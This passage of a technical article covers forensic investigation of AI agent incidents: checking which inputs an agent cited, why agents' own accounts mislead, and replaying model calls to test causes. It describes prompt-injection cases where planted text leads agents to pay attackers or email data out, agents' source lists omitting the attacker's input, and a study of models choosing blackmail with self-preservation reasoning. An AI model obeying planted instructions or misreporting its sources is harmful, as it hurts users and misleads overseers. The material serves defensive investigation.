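The likely answer for src-2 seems obvious, so the problem is easy to underestimate. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models guess in this situation. They used saved runs from the banking tests in AgentDojo, in which agents work in a simulated bank while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the identifiers of the inputs it was relying on, such as "in-3".

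The test used 64 runs with a suitable action, selected from 96, and one value from each, such as the account that received a payment. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as investigators with reasoning switched off. They had to identify which earlier records contained the value and which of those the agent had cited, or answer that the evidence was insufficient.

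In one case, the agent read a bill and then paid the account listed on it, citing "in-3". Both versions of the evidence contained the bill, the payment and the citation, but only one had a table row linking "in-3" to the bill. Without that row, a reader can tell that the bill contained the account number but not that the agent cited the bill. Sonnet gave the same correct answer both times, but the evidence supported it only in the version with the row.

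In 28 of the 64 cases, the reader needed the table to answer the question about citations.

| Reader | Table supplied | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, but it went on to answer a question that the evidence didn't settle.

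Yun and colleagues could tell that 22 of Sonnet's 26 guesses were right because they had the full records. A real investigator without the table would have 26 confident answers and couldn't tell which four were wrong. Luna's answers would have looked just as definite, though nine of its 21 guesses were wrong. Someone disputing a payment could reasonably ask for a record supporting the claim, and the investigator would have none to show them.

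Asking a second model doesn't solve this. In 11 cases, both readers gave the same correct answer, but the evidence didn't support it. Scoring only whether answers are right also hides the problem. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by the evidence from 26 to 49.

Replacing identifiers like "in-3" with random labels had little effect on Sonnet, which still made 26 unsupported claims, while Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14. Sonnet probably did not rely on the number in the identifier, and may have assumed that the agent cited whichever record contained the value.

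A simple program did better than either model. It searched the earlier records for the exact value, looked up the citation in the table, and declined to answer if it needed the table but didn't have it. It was correct in all 64 cases with the table and all 64 without it, although without it the correct response in 28 cases was to decline. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the researchers had defined the right answers by the same rules, but it shows that this part of an investigation doesn't need a language model. A model can still suggest where to look, provided a program then checks each claim against the records.

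The study's cases came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each model answered once per version of the evidence. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. They chose Sonnet after seeing Luna's results. Newer models with reasoning switched on might decline more often. The program only matches exact text, so it would miss an account number that the agent had reformatted. A supported citation shows which record the agent named, but doesn't show that the record influenced the agent.

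A harness can prevent the problem by saving the table with each run. If the harness didn't save it, the investigator should report src-2 as unresolved, even if it seems likely to refer to the web page.

### Asking the agent what it saw

Asking the agent what it saw is unreliable, because the model would answer from whatever the harness sends with the question, which here includes a summary that omits the user's request. The model might deny that there was such a request, or agree that there was because the question mentions one, as OpenClaw may have done with Yue.

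Systems that use agents to investigate their own failures give those agents the records again. In *POIROT* (2026), each agent receives the sections of the original session log in which it took part, then assesses what went wrong and questions the other agents. The agents' answers may be useful, but they are interpretations of the log and can't add evidence about what a model received. They also inherit the log's errors, such as including text that a compaction had already removed from the model's input.

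An explanation that the agent wrote during the run is better evidence, because the model still had the input when it wrote it, but it can omit the most important item. In a separate set of 54 attacked runs, Yun and colleagues found four in which the agent took an unauthorised action that could be traced in the records to the attacker's text. In all four, the agent's list of sources for that action omitted the input containing the text, though in two it had cited that input earlier. In the 64 cases, adding the agent's explanation to the tool log didn't help the readers find the records containing the value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

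The model's reasoning, if the log includes it, has similar weaknesses. Gruber and Hilgert found the reasoning summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash clear and detailed, but point out that investigators see only what the provider chose to return. An agent's account is most useful as a lead. If it mentions a file or web page, the investigator can look for it in the records, then check whether it was in the input to the call being reconstructed.

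## Testing a reconstruction by running the model again

The records of the invoice payment couldn't show whether the agent would have asked the user first if her request had still been in the input. An investigator can test this by running the same model many times on the rebuilt input for call 31, then many times on that input with the request restored, and counting the payments in each set. This method, called replay, involves running a model again on a recorded or rebuilt context to see how often it acts the same way.

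Replaying a call can check a reconstruction, because the model should produce the recorded action at a plausible rate if the reconstruction is correct. Replay can also test whether one part of the input mattered, because removing or restoring a part that did should change that rate. Chen's experiment with a hand-edited summary was this kind of test. Forty replays of call 31 would use just under a million input tokens, so cost is rarely an obstacle for a single call.

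### What counts as a plausible rate

Suppose the model pays the account ending in 9026 in 11 of 20 replays. The rebuilt input is consistent with the payment, but so are many slightly different inputs. Replay is more useful for choosing between two candidates. If the investigator doesn't know whether a compaction came before or after the harmful call, they can replay both versions. If the model takes the recorded action in 60 percent of replays with the first version and 5 percent with the second, the action is 12 times as probable with the first version.

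A low rate of reproducing the failure doesn't prove that the reconstruction is wrong, because investigators look at runs that went wrong, and those may be rare. If 10,000 similar inputs each had a 0.1 percent chance of producing a wrong payment, about ten would produce one. Twenty replays of any one of those ten runs would probably produce no wrong payments.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

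A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, with the temperature setting controlling how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* how one different token can lead to a different search, tool call or refund decision.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. But a replay at zero no longer uses the original run's settings, and Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that some of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting.

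Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers.

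The company asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that server load no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

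Rounding matters most when two tokens have nearly equal scores, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This variation therefore affects a close choice between paying and asking more than a near-certain one. Fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't remove the variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) fixed the seed for thousands of requests to OpenAI and still found differences at a few token positions.

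An investigator should therefore alternate between replays with and without the part under test, so that changes in server load affect both sets alike.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address after opening a supplier's document. The investigator replays the call that sent the email 20 times with the document and 20 times with a harmless document of similar length instead. The model sends the list in 12 of the 20 replays with the original document and in 1 of the 20 without it. If the document made no difference, at least 12 of the 13 emails would fall on its side by chance only about once in 4,600 tries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 36 to 81 percent with the document and almost zero to 25 percent without it.

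Two reruns provide little evidence that an action is rare. An action that occurs 78 percent of the time will be absent from both with probability 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 percent. If the action appears in 0 of 2 reruns, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is therefore about 78 percent. The limit is 14 percent after 0 of 20 and 5 percent after 0 of 60.

Yun and colleagues ran into this problem with a removal test in work before their study of citations. Only one case was eligible. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the input removed. The unauthorised action didn't recur in any of the four runs, so they reported the effect of removal as unidentified.

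If neither unchanged run reproduces the action, the test can't rule out the removed input as a cause, because removing it could not make the action any less frequent. An action that occurs in half of all runs would be absent from both unchanged runs a quarter of the time. Even if the action appeared in both runs with the input and neither run without it, chance alone would split two actions among four runs that way one time in six. The investigator should confirm that the unchanged input reproduces the action before removing anything.

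Identical repeats are also necessary as a control. In the main study by Yun and colleagues, renaming the citation identifiers changed GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about citations in 25 of 64 cases when it had no table. They ran each condition only once, so they could not tell how many answers would have changed without the renaming.

### Replaying one call or the rest of the run

An investigator can stop each replay at the model's next action or let the agent continue. *Beyond Skill Evolution* keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits only the context at that decision and compares the model's responses to both versions. Letting the agent continue takes more compute, and the run can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the edit. Stopping early is also safer, because the investigator can count a payment request without letting the harness carry it out.

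If the harm depended on several steps, the agent has to continue past the step being rerun, which makes the cause harder to locate. Suppose a planted message leads an agent to look up an order, decide on a refund and issue it. The decision goes either way with equal probability, and the other steps always go the same way. Rerunning from the decision prevents the refund half the time. Rerunning from the lookup does too, but only because it repeats the decision. Rerunning from the final step never prevents it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where rerunning can still change the outcome, which here is the decision. He tested the method on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

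An agent may also succeed on a second try by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, controlled for this in a simulated retail back office. They restored the state before a chosen step, checked that every earlier tool result matched byte for byte, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtracted the success rate of five continuations that repeated the original action. Of 78 tasks that an agent had failed and then failed again in at least two of three fresh attempts, they dropped 16 because repeating the original action led to success more than 20 percent of the time. They also caution that a correction that works may not be at the earliest cause of the failure.

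Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed the database changes from 596 failed customer-service runs. They could identify an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them (11.1 percent). Most of the other agents had stopped too early. Rerunning the model is better suited to incidents that involve a harmful action.

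A search for the harmful value can also miss the text that mattered. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the party of a governor of Hawaii. One passage gave only her name, but the agent needed that name for its next search. For 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted one document at a time and reran the rest of the search, which gave 23,322 document observations. About 36 percent of the documents helped the agent but didn't help a model given only the document and the question. Some of these effects may be noise, because running the agent at temperature zero, as the researchers did, doesn't remove all variation.

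### Choosing what to change

A long context can be edited in an enormous number of ways. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that scores each part of an agent's history, and then each sentence, for its influence on an action. In a test case where an agent sent private address data to an outsider, the method identified the email the agent retrieved and the planted sentence in it. An investigator could use such scores to decide what to remove first.

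Removing one part of the context at a time can miss causes that overlap. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve a company's funding email, and it often exposed the company's surveillance work to the investors. When they replaced the surveillance material in a legal review with mundane text, the rate of exposure fell from 65 percent to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered it to 35 percent, and it reached about 3 percent only when they removed several concerns together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after they had removed other concerns. Similarly, if two documents contain the same planted instruction, deleting just one of them may not change the model's behavior.

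Edits to a model's reasoning need particular care. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied open models that chose to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence of reasoning they tested. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although a reader might have taken them for the motive. The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had small, unstable effects, while sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger ones. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea didn't matter.

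Running the experiment is better than predicting its result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that sampled 30 responses per prompt and tested 5 to 15 edits for each odd behaviour it found. They then asked another model to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with tools that read the target model's internal activity than with the transcript alone.

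### Obstacles to replay

The provider may have retired the model, in which case a replay on its successor doesn't test the model the agent used. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a model can also change without a new name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects such changes by comparing the token probabilities that a service returns at different times. An operator could save these probabilities for a few fixed prompts every day and check after an incident whether they had shifted. Open models avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy. Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

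Hidden text makes some edits impossible. An investigator can include an encrypted compaction item in a replay, but nobody outside the provider can delete one sentence from it. Anthropic's signed summaries can't be edited either. The investigator could paste an edited summary into an ordinary message, but this would also change how the model receives it. The provider may also have changed, since the incident, the instructions it adds.

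Tools cause trouble when the replay continues past the first action. The supplier's page may have changed, the old database may be gone, and a live payment tool could pay the supplier again. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, simulated tools and recorded results. A recorded result helps only if the agent makes the same call again, so if it searches for something new, someone has to invent an answer.

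An invented answer may also make the model treat the replay as a test and behave differently. If the replay sends exactly the same input as the original call, the model can't tell the two apart. The risk comes from placeholders for missing text, edits that don't fit and simulated tool results. Aditya and Gerson checked for this in their invented scenario. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and it behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs anyway, which is a sensible precaution, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

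### Presence, sufficiency and cause

An investigator might make three different claims about the supplier's document in the customer-list example.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The document was in the input | The saved request, or a rebuilt input that includes the document as recorded text, with no later edit that removed it |
| The document was sufficient to produce the action | Repeated replays in which the model often acts with the document and rarely without it |
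| The document caused the action in the original run | Evidence for both other claims, from the original model and settings, and tests of other possible causes |

Replaying a call can't show that a particular piece of text was in the original input. A planted sentence might make the model send the list every time in a test, but it can't explain the original behavior if the harness cut it off before the original call. Whether the sentence is enough to cause the behavior also depends on the rest of the input, since the same document might have no effect on an agent whose user had forbidden outside emails.

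If the measured rates are reliable, replays can be used to estimate how likely it is that the document was necessary for the model's action. The model sends the list in 60 of every 100 runs with the document and in 5 of every 100 without it. At most 5 of the 60 would therefore have happened anyway, so the document was necessary in at least 55 of the 60, or 92 percent. This assumes that both measured rates are exact. If the true rates are at the least favourable ends of their ranges, 36 percent with the document and 25 percent without it, that minimum falls to 31 percent. With 100 replays on each side and the same measured rates, it would be about 77 percent, so an investigator who intends to blame the document should run more than 20 on each side.

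The result of rerunning the model describes runs like the original, not the original itself. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) presents a method that gets closer to the original run. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. The method finds random numbers that would have produced the agent's tokens and reuses them with an edited prompt, so that the new run stays close to the old one. This requires the model's scores for the candidate tokens, which hosted services rarely provide in full, so it is mainly an option for open models.
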